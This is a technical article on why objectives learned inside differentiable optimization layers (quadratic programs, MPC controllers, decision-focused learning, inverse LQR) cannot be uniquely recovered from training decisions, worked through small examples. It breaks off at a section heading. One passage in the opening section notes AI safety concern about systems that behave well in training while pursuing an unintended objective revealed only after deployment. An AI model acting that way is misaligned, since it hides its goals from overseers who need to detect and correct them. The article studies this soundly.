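# Non-identifiability of objectives learned inside optimization layers

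## Optimization layers and what their training can see

An optimization layer is a neural network layer that outputs the solution to an optimization problem. Where an ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple function to the result, an optimization layer uses its input to set up a problem, such as finding the shortest route or the best sequence of steering commands, and runs a solver on it. During training, gradient descent adjusts some of the numbers that define the problem, along with the rest of the network.

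A network with an optimization layer contains an explicit objective that anyone can read, which most networks lack. However, training scores only the layer's solutions, not the objective itself, so two objectives with the same solutions on the training data get the same score. This non-identifiability matters to anyone who uses the learned objective to describe the process behind the data or to predict what the network will do in new conditions. AI safety researchers worry about a harder form of the same problem, in which a system behaves well throughout training while pursuing an objective that nobody intended, and the difference appears only after deployment. Optimization layers give them a case small enough to analyze exactly. Some of these researchers have argued for building optimizers into networks on purpose, so that people can at least inspect the objective.

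In symbols, the layer computes

x∗(u; θ) = argmin f(x, u; θ), over all x in F(u).

Here u is the context, the input that defines one instance of the problem. F(u) is the feasible set, the decisions that satisfy that instance's constraints, and x∗ is the decision that the layer outputs. The function f is the inner objective, with learned parameters θ. "Argmin" means the x at which f is smallest; a layer that maximizes fits the same definition with the sign of f reversed. The inner objective is separate from the training loss, which gradient descent minimizes over θ only during training. The solver minimizes f over x, with θ fixed, every time the layer runs, including after training.

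Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) generalize this definition in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*. They let θ enter the constraints too, and they assume that each problem has a single solution. A network that learns the wrong constraints can output a decision that the real ones forbid. Partly for that reason, almost all the work that Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) survey in *Decision-Focused Learning* puts the learned parameters only in the objective.

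### Passing a gradient through a solver

Training the layer by gradient descent requires the derivative of the decision with respect to θ, but the solution of a constrained problem rarely has a formula to differentiate. In *Deep Inverse Optimization*, Tan, Delong and Terekhov (2018) treat every iteration of the solver as a layer and backpropagate through all of them, which is called unrolling. The more common method ignores the solver's steps and differentiates the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any solution must satisfy. A small quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints) shows how this works.

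Suppose a layer divides u hours of heating between two rooms, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the ideal hours for each room. The layer solves

minimize ½(x₁ − θ₁)² + ½(x₂ − θ₂)², subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ u.

The KKT conditions attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint, which measures how hard the constraint presses on the decision. At the solution,

x₁ − θ₁ + λ = 0,

x₂ − θ₂ + λ = 0,

λ(x₁ + x₂ − u) = 0,

and the constraint itself holds. In the first two lines the pull of the objective balances the pressure of the constraint. The third line allows pressure only when the decision uses up the whole budget. With θ = (3, 2) and u = 2, the budget falls three hours short of the ideal, λ is 1.5, and each room gives up an hour and a half. The decision is (1.5, 0.5).

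Now change θ by a small amount and keep u as it is. The conditions must go on holding, so as long as the budget binds,

dx₁ + dλ = dθ₁, dx₂ + dλ = dθ₂, dx₁ + dx₂ = 0.

These are three linear equations in three unknowns, and they give dx₁ = ½(dθ₁ − dθ₂) and dx₂ = −dx₁. This derivative does not depend on how the solver found its answer. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) derives the matrix version for general quadratic programs. Its solver already factorizes essentially the same matrix to find the solution, so the backward pass takes almost no extra computation. When the objective is strictly convex and the equality constraints are independent, the derivative exists for all but a negligible set of parameters. The exceptions include points where a constraint is about to start or stop binding.

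One training step on this example shows the difficulty. The data is a single decision, (1.5, 0.5) at u = 2, which the true θ = (3, 2) produced. The layer starts at θ = (2, 2) and outputs (1, 1). If the training loss is half the squared distance between the two decisions, its derivative with respect to x is (−0.5, 0.5), and the equations above give the same derivative with respect to θ. A gradient step of size one moves θ to (2.5, 1.5). The layer now outputs (1.5, 0.5) and the loss is zero, so training stops, although θ is still half an hour too low for both rooms. While the budget binds, the decision depends on θ only through the difference θ₁ − θ₂, which training got right.

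### The main families

OptNet put quadratic programs inside networks. Its main demonstration was a 4×4 version of Sudoku. Trained on 9,000 solved puzzles without the rules, the layer learned most of the constraints within three passes over the data, and it did much better on unseen puzzles than a convolutional network that overfitted. Agrawal and colleagues then extended the method to a large class of convex problems. The user writes the problem in close to ordinary mathematical notation, and the software, CVXPYLayers, converts it to a standard form, solves it and differentiates the solution. CVXPYLayers works with PyTorch, JAX and MLX, according to *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026).

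In control engineering, an optimization layer can perform model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses a model of the system's dynamics to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next several time steps, carries out the first action, and plans again. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos et al., 2018) made this procedure differentiable, so that a network can learn the cost, the dynamics or both. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses such a controller as the last stage of a larger network. An adapter converts the network's hidden states into costs and tracking targets, so the network computes a new inner objective for each input.

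Decision-focused learning is used for planning problems in operations research. A network predicts unknown costs, such as tomorrow's travel times, and a solver picks the best decision under those predicted costs. The network is trained to improve the quality of that decision rather than the accuracy of its predictions. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, credit the approach to Donti and colleagues (2017), Wilder and colleagues (2019) and Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022).

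### Imitation and decision loss

The family a layer belongs to matters less for identifiability than the form of its training signal. In imitation, the data record the decisions that an expert or another controller made in each context. The training loss is a distance between the layer's decision and the recorded decision x̄, typically ‖x∗(u; θ) − x̄‖², and does not include the true objective.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how little a good fit can imply. They generated 300 random linear programs, chose a random corner of each feasible set as the target decision, and trained from a random cost vector until the solver's answer matched the target. With the best of twenty hyperparameter settings for each program, the final error was always below 10⁻⁴, and they conclude that the method reliably learns the cost vector. But the targets were not generated from a cost vector, so the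 method could only find one that reproduced the target, not recover a true one.

Imitation can recover the expert's true objective when the family of candidate objectives is narrow. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* reports experiments on two standard toy systems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, in which the learner saw only the expert's actions and in many cases recovered the expert's true cost and dynamics. The cost was restricted to a weighted distance to a goal state, which presumably left few other costs that could explain the same actions.

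The other signal is decision loss. Here the data hold the true costs c of past cases, the network predicts costs ĉ, and the training loss is the regret, the amount by which the layer's decision is worse than the best one under the true costs:

regret = f(x∗(ĉ), c) − f(x∗(c), c).

The ambiguity remains even though the true objective is available during training. Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with a knapsack that has room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predicted values of (1.5, 3), (1.5, 4) and (0.5, 3) all lead to the right choice, the second item, and to zero regret, although the last prediction puts the first item at a fifth of its worth. The prediction (2.5, 2) has a smaller squared error than (0.5, 3) but leads to the wrong choice. In one respect regret is even less informative than an imitation loss, because it does not distinguish between decisions that are equally good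 under the true costs, while an imitation loss does.

For both signals the chain rule has the same shape. With ω for the network's weights and L for the training loss,

dL/dω = dL/dx∗ · dx∗/dĉ · dĉ/dω.

The middle factor is the derivative obtained from the KKT conditions, and the gradient of the loss reaches the inner objective only through it. If two inner objectives give the same decision in every training context, any loss that is a function of the decision has the same value for both, so no training algorithm, gradient-based or not, can use that loss to tell them apart. Two-stage training avoids this problem because it fits the predicted costs directly to the true costs and uses the solver only afterwards. This requires data on the true costs, which imitation lacks. Decision-focused learning deliberately gives up the direct fit to get better decisions from imperfect predictions.

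Lee and colleagues give the gradient of the regret for the case where the objective is strictly convex, the binding constraints are independent, and small changes do not alter which constraints bind. The gradient is then the prediction error, rescaled by the curvature of the objective, with every component that pushes straight against the binding constraints removed. In the heating example, an error that raises both rooms' ideals by the same amount is such a component, so it does not appear in the gradient.

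Linear objectives let through less still. Consider two activities that share two machines, each with six hours available:

maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

If the true weights are w = (3, 2), the best decision is (2, 2), the corner at which both machines are fully busy. Weights of (3.1, 2) give the same decision. The solution of a linear program stays the same until the weights cross a threshold, and then it jumps to another corner, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A common fix adds a small quadratic term to smooth the jumps. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with this smoothing, the regret remains constant over large regions, and recommends surrogate losses, which are substitutes for regret with more useful gradients.

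### Identifiability

The inner objective given by θ is identifiable from a set of training contexts if every θ′ that yields the same decisions in all of those contexts gives an objective that differs from it only harmlessly. A difference is harmless if it cannot change the decision on any feasible set, including ones that never occurred in training.

The standard example of a harmless difference between objectives is scale. If f(x∗) ≤ f(x) for every feasible x, then a·f(x∗) ≤ a·f(x) for any a > 0, whatever the feasible set. In the two-activity example, w = (6, 4) and w = (3, 2) are therefore the same objective for practical purposes. Adding a constant to the objective is also harmless because it preserves the inequality. Amos and Kolter noticed a similar redundancy in the constraints, where multiplying a row of the constraint matrix and its right-hand side by the same positive number does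 not change the problem. They suspected that such redundancy makes the layers harder to tune.

The constant has to multiply the whole objective, though. Doubling θ in the heating example from (2.5, 1.5) to (5, 3) moves the decision at u = 2 from (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0), because it changes the ideals but not the weight on missing them. When a network computes a new objective for each input, the constant can differ between inputs without affecting the decisions, so comparing the size of a cost weight across two inputs means little unless some fixed term in the objective provides a common unit.

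Other differences in the weights can lead to worse decisions when the constraints change. In the two-activity example, the weights (2, 3) also make (2, 2) the best decision, as do the other weights in the normal cone at that point. But (2, 3) is not a multiple of the true weights (3, 2), and it ranks the activities in the opposite order. If a new constraint limits the two activities to three units in total, the best decision under the true weights is (3, 0), which is worth 9. A layer with the weights (2, 3) outputs (0, 3), which is worth 6 under the true weights, for a regret of 3. Both sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the data could not be used to detect this error.

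Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with failure to fit, but a better optimizer cannot fix it, because the wrong objective already fits perfectly. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* reports an example of failure to fit. In one experiment, the expert and learner had the same cost, and the learner had to recover the dynamics by imitation. Four of eight random starting points led to the true dynamics, and the rest ended far from them. These unsuccessful runs had got stuck in local minima of the imitation loss, so the learner was also failing to imitate the expert, and a better optimizer might have helped.

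It also makes sense to check how well a layer fits before interpreting its learned parameters. Amos and Kolter trained a layer to remove noise from signals, with a learned matrix in its objective, and found that the matrix came to resemble the one used in total variation denoising, a standard method. They took this as a sign that total variation denoising is the right way to think about the data. But the learned objective did not fit well. The layer's test error was 53.3, against 16.5 for total variation denoising, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

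To say what a layer has learned, we therefore need to know which objectives fit the training decisions, which of them training selected, and in what new conditions they would disagree. For the heating layer, we can work out all three by hand. Given the one decision (1.5, 0.5) at u = 2, the objectives that fit are those with θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 2, a half-line that includes the true objective. The starting point determined which of them training selected, because the gradient never changes θ₁ + θ₂ while the budget binds. From (2, 2) the layer ended at (2.5, 1.5), and from (5, 5) it would have ended at (5.5, 4.5). The learned (2.5, 1.5) and the true (3, 2) give identical decisions for every budget up to four hours, so more observations in that range would not have distinguished them. Above four hours, the learned layer's heating times stay at 2.5 and 1.5, while those under the true objective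 rise to 3 and 2.

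## Finding every objective that fits the training decisions

For the heating layer, a few lines of algebra gave every objective that fits. Inverse optimization, a branch of operations research, addresses the same task for larger problems. It starts from decisions and works back to an optimization problem that would produce them. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, use the term "inverse-feasible set" for the parameters that make an observed decision optimal. The consistent set contains the parameters that make every training decision optimal.

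Economists had earlier studied a version of this question as revealed preference. In that theory, a finite list of choices fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when the choices satisfy a cyclical consistency condition, and the utility function is then generally not unique (summarized in Washburn and Simons, 2026, *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps*). In operations research, Burton and Toint (1992) estimated a network's link costs from observed shortest paths. Early methods of this kind compared the observed decision with every other feasible one, which is impractical for most problems. Ahuja and Orlin (2001) used the optimality conditions instead, and showed that the inverse problem of a linear program can itself be a linear program.

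Their program returns only the objective in the consistent set that is closest to a prior guess. This is convenient for design problems, where a planner wants prices that will induce a given decision and any prices in the set will do. It is less helpful for finding out what a decision-maker was optimizing, because the answer depends on the guess. Computing the whole set is better for that purpose, and the simplest case is a one-shot problem, where no decision affects a later one.

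### The cone behind a single decision

In the two-activity example, machine A has the constraint x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6 and machine B has the constraint 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6. The feasible set has four corners, (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The training data contain only the decision (2, 2), which the true weights (3, 2) produced. An analyst who knows the constraints wants to find every w that would have led to this decision.

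With multipliers λ for the machines and μ for the limits x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, all of them nonnegative, the KKT conditions give

w₁ = λ_A + 2λ_B − μ₁,

w₂ = 2λ_A + λ_B − μ₂.

At (2, 2) both activities are above zero, so μ₁ and μ₂ vanish, and solving for the other two gives

λ_A = (2w₂ − w₁)/3, λ_B = (2w₁ − w₂)/3.

λ_A and λ_B are both nonnegative exactly when w₁/2 ≤ w₂ ≤ 2w₁. The true weights give λ_A = 1/3 and λ_B = 4/3.

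These weights, and no others, make (2, 2) optimal. If both multipliers are nonnegative, multiplying each machine's constraint by its multiplier and adding the two gives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≤ 6λ_A + 6λ_B for every feasible x. Equality holds at (2, 2), so no other decision is worth more. If one multiplier is negative, some feasible move from (2, 2) improves the objective. For example, the weights (3, 1) give λ_A = −1/3. Trading two units of the second activity for one of the first keeps machine B full, frees three hours on machine A and raises the value from 8 to 9.

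The argument works for any linear program. If the constraints are aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, a feasible point z maximizes w·x exactly when w is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the vectors aᵢ whose constraints bind at z. These sums form the normal cone at z. Each aᵢ is perpendicular to the boundary of its constraint and points out of the feasible set. If the layer minimizes w·x instead, the same condition applies to −w.

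In the example, the cone spans the 36.9 degrees between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), or 41% of the positive directions. In half of the remaining directions, w₂/w₁ is below ½ and (3, 0) is best; in the other half, the ratio is above 2 and (0, 3) is best.

The conditions are linear in w and λ, so an analyst can use a linear program, without drawing the consistent set, to find the largest and smallest value of any linear quantity over it. With w₁ fixed at 1, w₂ can be anything from 0.5 to 2. The data therefore don't establish that the layer gives the first activity more weight than the second, even though this is true of the weights that produced the data.

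### Why repeating the observation does not help

Some decisions would narrow down the weights much more. At (2.5, 1) only machine B is full, so the normal cone is a single ray and the weights must be a multiple of (2, 1). At an interior point such as (1, 1) no constraint binds, and only w = 0 fits. Corners narrow down the weights least, but they are the typical decisions.

Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that, for any bounded feasible set with linear constraints, the best decision is a unique corner with probability one if the weights come from a distribution with a density. Two corners tie only when w is exactly perpendicular to the line between them. There are finitely many pairs, and each ties with probability zero. A decision such as (2.5, 1) thus requires weights that lie exactly on one ray, and even then the solver could have returned any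 other point on the same edge.

At a corner in n dimensions, at least n binding constraints have linearly independent normals, so the cone has full dimension. If the corner is the only best decision, the true weights lie strictly inside the cone, and any small enough change in the weights leaves the decision unchanged. The cone depends only on the corner, so a data set that contains (2, 2) ten thousand times still allows any ratio between ½ and 2.

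Repetition helps locate the decision when the records are noisy. Ahmadi and colleagues propose pooled inverse optimization, which fits one optimal decision to all the records and returns it with its cone, while the standard formulations fit a separate optimum to each record. With a squared loss, the method needs only the average record. If that average violates a constraint, the estimate is the nearest feasible point. For K independent records whose errors have mean zero, the estimate's expected distance from the true decision is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared length of an error.

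Their experiments on random linear programs with known costs show that a method can produce accurate decisions without identifying the true cost. In problems with ten variables, the median error of the pooled decision fell from 1.5 to 0.06 as the number of records rose from 10 to 10,000. The fitted cost vector almost always lay in the true cone, but its median cosine with the true cost stayed between 0.07 and 0.23 across problem sizes, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A competing method reached 0.28 to 0.74, but no method identified the true cost. The pooled method's cosines are low partly because it chooses the normal of a single constraint, which lies on the boundary of the cone. A more central vector would probably have been closer to the true cost, but nothing in the data would have favored it over the other vectors in the cone.

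Vectors on the boundary also allow ties between decisions. With the weights (2, 1), the decision (2, 2) is optimal, but so is every other point on machine B's edge, and a solver may return (3, 0). Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2020), in *Inverse Learning*, describe this as a usual result of inverse linear programming. In the later experiments, re-solving the ten-variable problems with the fitted costs gave median decision errors of 66 to 81. An objective that makes the training decision optimal may therefore fail to reproduce it unless the analyst also rules out ties.

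Noise can also make an objective look identified when it is not. Suppose the true decision is (2, 2) and the average record is (2.3, 1.9), which exceeds each machine's available hours. The nearest feasible point is (2.1, 1.8). Only machine B is full there, so the fitted cone is the single ray through (2, 1), which does not contain the true weights (3, 2). The same thing happened in most of the synthetic tests in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*. With four to seven records of a corner decision, the cone at the unrounded estimate contained the true cost in at most 6% of instances.

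The remedy is to round the estimate to a nearby corner and keep the corner if the fit is not much worse. In the example, machine A has the least spare capacity, so rounding leads back to (2, 2) and the full cone. In the ten-variable problems, rounding recovered the exact corner in 75% of instances with ten records and in all instances with a thousand. But with few and very noisy records, it chose a wrong corner in 40% to 46% of instances. The list of binding constraints can also change easily, as it did in the paper's diet data. The method took two recorded days of eating for each of 217 women and found, for each day, the nearest diet that met a set of nutrient limits. The same limits were binding on both days for only 14% of the women.

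For a trained layer, an analyst can avoid this source of error by computing the cone at the layer's own outputs, where the solver also supplies the multipliers. This gives the set of objectives that explain the layer's decisions, which is the same as the set for the expert's decisions only if the layer fits the expert.

### Strictly convex objectives

Replacing a linear objective, which makes the solver jump from corner to corner, with a strictly convex one does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Strict convexity guarantees that each objective has only one best decision, but several objectives can still share that decision, which identifiability does not allow.

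Consider a layer that minimizes

f(x) = (x − m)ᵀQ(x − m), with m = (2, 2).

The function f has its minimum at m, and the positive definite matrix Q sets how steeply it rises in each direction. Whenever m is feasible, every such Q gives the decision m, because f is zero there and positive everywhere else. Training contexts in which m is feasible therefore give no information about Q, however many there are.

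Adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 reduces the total by one unit, and the two objectives, which gave the same decision without it, now give different ones. With Q = diag(1, 1), the reduction is split equally between the two activities, and the decision is (1.5, 1.5). With Q = diag(1, 9), a shortfall in the second activity is penalized nine times as heavily as an equal shortfall in the first. The marginal penalties must be equal at the best decision, so 2 − x₁ = 9(2 − x₂), and the layer outputs (1.1, 1.9).

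For a convex objective f and constraints that meet a mild regularity condition, z minimizes f exactly when the negative gradient of f at z lies in the normal cone at z. The bowl meets this condition at m because its gradient there is zero, and every normal cone contains zero. A training decision restricts the objective only through its gradient at that point, so any other convex function whose negative gradient there lies in the normal cone fits as well.

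When the objective is a weighted sum of known functions, f = θ₁φ₁ + … + θₚφₚ, *Pooled Inverse Optimization* gives the exact condition for identifying the weights from decisions at which a single constraint binds with a positive multiplier. At each decision, the gradient of f must have no component tangent to the constraint boundary. Because f is linear in θ, this requirement gives a set of linear equations in θ. The weights are unique up to scale exactly when the equations from all the decisions together have rank p − 1.

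If Q is diagonal, p is 2, and the decision (1.5, 1.5) gives the one equation needed, q₁₁ = q₂₂. If Q may also have an off-diagonal entry q₁₂, p is 3, but the decision still gives only q₁₁ = q₂₂. Lowering the limit from three units to two moves the decision to (1, 1) but gives the same equation. A constraint in a different direction is more useful. Under the limit x₁ ≤ 1 alone, the layer outputs x₂ = 2 + q₁₂/q₂₂, which determines q₁₂ relative to q₂₂.

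### One objective shared across contexts

The same distinction between moving a constraint and tilting it applies to linear programs. Suppose the hours available on the two machines change from day to day while the weights stay the same. With eight hours on machine A and seven on machine B, the best decision under the true weights is (2, 3). The same two constraints bind as at (2, 2), so the cone is the same. A data set of this kind can contain thousands of different contexts and decisions and still leave the ratio of the weights anywhere between ½ and 2.

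A day on which the two activities may total at most three units is more informative. The true weights then give the decision (3, 0), which is optimal among positive weights exactly when w₁ ≥ w₂. The same w must make both days' decisions optimal, so it lies in the intersection of the two cones, where w₂/w₁ is between ½ and 1. This intersection spans 18.4 degrees, half the previous angle, and the data now support the claim that the first activity is worth at least as much as the second.

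More contexts can shrink the intersection further, but no finite number can reduce it to a single ray if every decision is the unique best one under the true weights. The true weights then lie strictly inside each cone, so some small ball around them lies inside all the cones. With linear objectives, exact identification therefore requires ties, infinitely many contexts, or restrictions that the analyst imposes on the weights.

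Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, state a condition under which the unlimited supply is enough. It has three parts:

- Each recorded decision is optimal under the true parameter θ₀, apart from independent noise with mean zero and finite variance.
- For every other allowed θ, contexts in which the optimal decisions under θ and θ₀ lie a positive distance apart occur with positive probability.
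- For each allowed θ, contexts with tied optimal decisions have probability zero.

The requirement about other values of θ rules out rival objectives. Whether it holds depends as much on the distribution of contexts as on the form of the objective. If the two-activity problem never changes, (2, 3) and (3, 2) lead to the same decision with probability one, so the requirement fails. The requirement also assumes that the analyst has removed harmless differences such as scale.

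The paper's application to thermostats is small enough to work through. A person chooses an indoor temperature x between 70 and 76 °F when it is u degrees outside, by minimizing

θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)².

The first term is the wish to save energy and the second is a preference for a temperature θ₂ degrees above the outdoor one. The fixed coefficient of 1 on the second term settles the scale. Away from the limits, the best setting is

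x = (76θ₁ + θ₂ + u)/(1 + θ₁).

At u = 60, a person with θ = (1, 10) and a person with θ = (3, 4) both choose 73 °F. At u = 62, the first chooses 74 °F and the second 73.5 °F. Without noise, two outdoor temperatures are enough to identify θ, because the slope of the setting against the outdoor temperature gives θ₁ and the intercept then gives θ₂. On days when the setting is stuck at 70 or 76 °F, the exact decision gives only an inequality on θ.

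Aswani and colleagues fitted this model to records from a thermostat in a Berkeley building. With 1,000 records, their method predicted held-out settings with an error of 1.31, against about 2.2 for two older methods. Nobody knows the occupants' true θ, so the experiment could not test whether the method had recovered it.

The paper calls an estimate risk consistent if, as the data grow, its predictions become as good as any the chosen model can make on contexts from the same distribution. The estimate is estimation consistent if the parameter converges to its true value. Only estimation consistency needs the identifiability condition. Predictions on held-out contexts that resemble the training ones can therefore be excellent and keep improving even when the learned inner objective is wrong.

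Imitation training of optimization layers minimizes the squared distance between the optimal decision and the recorded one. Minimizing this loss exactly provably leads to the true parameter under the identifiability condition and some regularity assumptions. Older methods minimize how far the records are from satisfying the optimality conditions, and they can converge to the wrong parameter even when the identifiability condition holds. However, minimizing the squared distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to achieve it.

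Varied contexts can sometimes identify an entire unknown function. In the theoretical preprint by Washburn and Simons, the decision v minimizes rΨ(v) + Ψ(u − v), where Ψ is an unknown smooth, symmetric, strictly convex function and the experimenter controls u and r. At the best decision, r times the slope of Ψ at v equals the slope at u − v, so each observation gives the ratio of two slopes. Noiseless observations at all positive values of u and r determine Ψ up to scale. But if r is always 1, the best decision is v = u/2 for every such Ψ, so even infinitely many values of u provide no information about Ψ.

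### A new objective for every context

All these intersections require θ to be the same in every context. In many models, however, an upstream network computes a new objective from each input, as in decision-focused learning and the controller in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*.

Such a network outputs weights w(u) in context u. It fits the data as long as each w(uᵢ) lies in the cone of the i-th training decision. In the two-activity example, the network could output (2, 3) on ordinary days and (5, 1) on days with the three-unit limit. It would make the right decision on both kinds of day but rank the activities in opposite orders. The cones are not intersected, so a second context does not correct the error in the first.

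Fitting the training decisions does not restrict which corner of the feasible set a flexible enough network picks in a new context. Every corner is optimal for some weights, and the network can output those weights in the new context without changing its behavior on the training contexts. Real networks are usually smoother than this, but the architecture and training procedure produce that smoothness, not the requirement to fit the data.

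In one intermediate case between a fixed w and a fully flexible network, the weights are a linear function of d context features, w(u) = Wu, with one matrix W for all contexts. Each training decision then imposes linear inequalities on W, and the consistent set is again an intersection. If the training contexts have linearly independent feature vectors, which is possible only when there are at most d of them, then for any choice of weights in those contexts, some W produces them all. Sharing W therefore doesn't restrict how the weights vary across the training contexts. With many more contexts than features, it can be quite restrictive.

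This suggests testing larger networks by training the upstream part to output arbitrary weight vectors on the training contexts. If the training succeeds, an analyst should assume that each context restricts only its own objective. If it fails, the architecture may exclude some combinations of weights, or the optimizer may not have found them.

Decision-focused learning aims to recover a function from contexts to costs rather than a single cost vector, because costs such as travel times change from day to day. The set of functions consistent with the training decisions is much larger than the cone of cost vectors consistent with any one decision.

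### Zero objectives, normalizations and learned constraints

The zero objective makes every feasible decision optimal, so it belongs to every set of consistent objectives unless the analyst excludes it. Babier, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation in Inverse Linear Optimization*, exclude it by requiring the cost vector to have norm 1, which makes the inverse problem nonconvex. But if the norm is the largest absolute coefficient, one can solve the problem with 2n linear programs, each fixing one of the n coefficients at +1 or −1.

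A model that is wrong about the decision-makers can recover a wrong objective even when zero is excluded. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, consider a population that wants both x₁ and x₂ to be small, subject to 6x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + 6x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. People differ in how they trade off the two goals, so their decisions lie along two edges of the feasible triangle. An analyst who treats the decisions as noisy copies of a single one gets their average, (0.375, 0.375), an interior point that only the zero objective explains. If the analyst requires a boundary point, the closest is (0.5, 0.5), and the only costs that fit are multiples of (−1, −1). This objective is unique up to scale, but it implies that people want both quantities to be as large as possible, when they actually want both to be small.

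The choice of normalization can also leave only one consistent objective. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* gives the example of a cost-minimizing decision at the origin, with constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The cost vectors consistent with this decision form the 45-degree cone between (1, 0) and (1, −1). A common normalization requires costs to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which leaves only (1, 0). This conclusion is justified if the analyst knows that costs cannot be negative, but if the analyst chose the restriction for convenience, the data have not identified the cost vector.

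A normalization affects how large the consistent set looks, even when it excludes no relevant objective. The cone in the two-activity example covers 41% of the positive directions by angle. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the same cone covers values of w₁ from ⅓ to ⅔, a third of its range. Either figure can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen objective fits only if there is a reason to choose objectives uniformly on that scale.

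The constraints have so far been assumed known. Chan and colleagues note that work on inverse linear programs generally estimates either the objective or the constraints and takes the other as given. This makes sense because, for any nonzero w, the constraint w·x ≤ w·z makes z an optimal decision. In the two-activity example, the weights (1, 5) lie far outside the cone at (2, 2), but they lead to that decision if training can replace machine A's constraint with x₂ ≤ 2. When a layer learns both its objective and its constraints, an error in one can offset an error in the other.

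The same problem is harder to spot in the heating layer, because both explanations are reasonable. With ideals of (3, 2) and a hard limit of two hours, the layer's decision was (1.5, 0.5), and the multiplier on the limit was 1.5. Replacing the limit with a price of 1.5 per hour in the objective leaves the KKT conditions for the two rooms unchanged, so the decision stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from this decision whether a household has run out of heating hours or is saving money. If the ideal for the first room rises to 4, the household with the limit moves to (2, 0), taking the extra half hour from the second room, while the one that pays by the hour moves to (2.5, 0.5).

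## Control layers with a quadratic cost

Each decision a control layer makes, such as in the MPC layers described earlier, affects later ones, unlike in the problems so far. The layer replans at every step, and its planning horizon is the number of steps each plan covers. Inferring such a planner's objective from its behavior is called inverse optimal control. The inferred objective depends on the dynamics, the rule by which controls change the state, because the same controls can serve different objectives in different systems.

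In control theory, x denotes the state and u denotes the control. The context of a control layer is the current state, and its decision is the planned controls.

### Kalman's question

The standard model is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The state has n components, such as positions and velocities, and the control has m components, such as forces. The dynamics are x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the next state, and each step costs

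xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

The matrix Q penalizes states away from zero and R penalizes effort. Q must be positive semidefinite and R positive definite. With an infinite horizon, the best control is a linear feedback u = Kx, with the gain

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The matrix P gives the lowest possible future cost from each state, xᵀPx, and comes from the Riccati equation

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

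In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question: which quadratic costs, if any, make a given feedback law optimal? Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, give the answer in a form that a computer can check. The gain K is optimal for Q and R exactly when some positive semidefinite P satisfies

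Q + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0,

RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0.

The second equation means that no small change in the current control would lower the total cost. For a known K, both equations are linear in P, Q and R, so the costs consistent with K form a convex set, much as the weights consistent with a linear program's solution form a normal cone. Palan and colleagues point out that the cost is generally not unique, even up to scale.

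Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give an example in which the optimal feedback does not determine the cost even when R is known. The system can be read as a cart with velocity v and position p, where v′ = v + u and p′ = p + v. The true cost per step is p² + u². Adding a(v² + 2pv) to it, for any a between 0 and 1, leaves the optimal feedback unchanged.

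The extra cost at each step is v² + 2pv = (p + v)² − p² = p′² − p². Summed over time, these terms cancel except at the two ends. The starting position is fixed, and any plan with finite cost brings the cart to position zero, so the extra cost is the same for all such plans. This is a case of reward shaping, which also occurs in planners with learned rewards.

Zhang and Ringh prove that, when R is known, another Q gives the same feedback exactly when it differs by ΔP − AᵀΔPA for some nonzero symmetric ΔP that satisfies BᵀΔP = 0 and keeps both Q and P positive semidefinite. The condition BᵀΔP = 0 means that the current control cannot affect the extra term at the next step. When there are as many independent controls as states, only ΔP = 0 satisfies this condition, so the feedback determines Q.

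The two costs give the same behavior at every state under an infinite horizon, but a shorter horizon can break the cancellation. Suppose the planner has a horizon of one step and counts the cost of the next state. At v = 1 and p = 0, the next position is 1 whatever the control, so the planner applies no control under the true cost. With a = ½, the extra term penalizes the next velocity, and the planner brakes with u = −⅔.

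If the cost may also include products of state and control, every linear feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost. The cost (u − Kx)ᵀ(u − Kx) is zero when u = Kx and positive otherwise, whatever the dynamics. The cost matrix in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* covers the state and control together, so its general form allows such a cost. A layer that learned this cost would have a readable objective, but the objective would only restate the controller. The layer would still output u = Kx after a change in the dynamics, even if that made the system unstable.

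### One planning step

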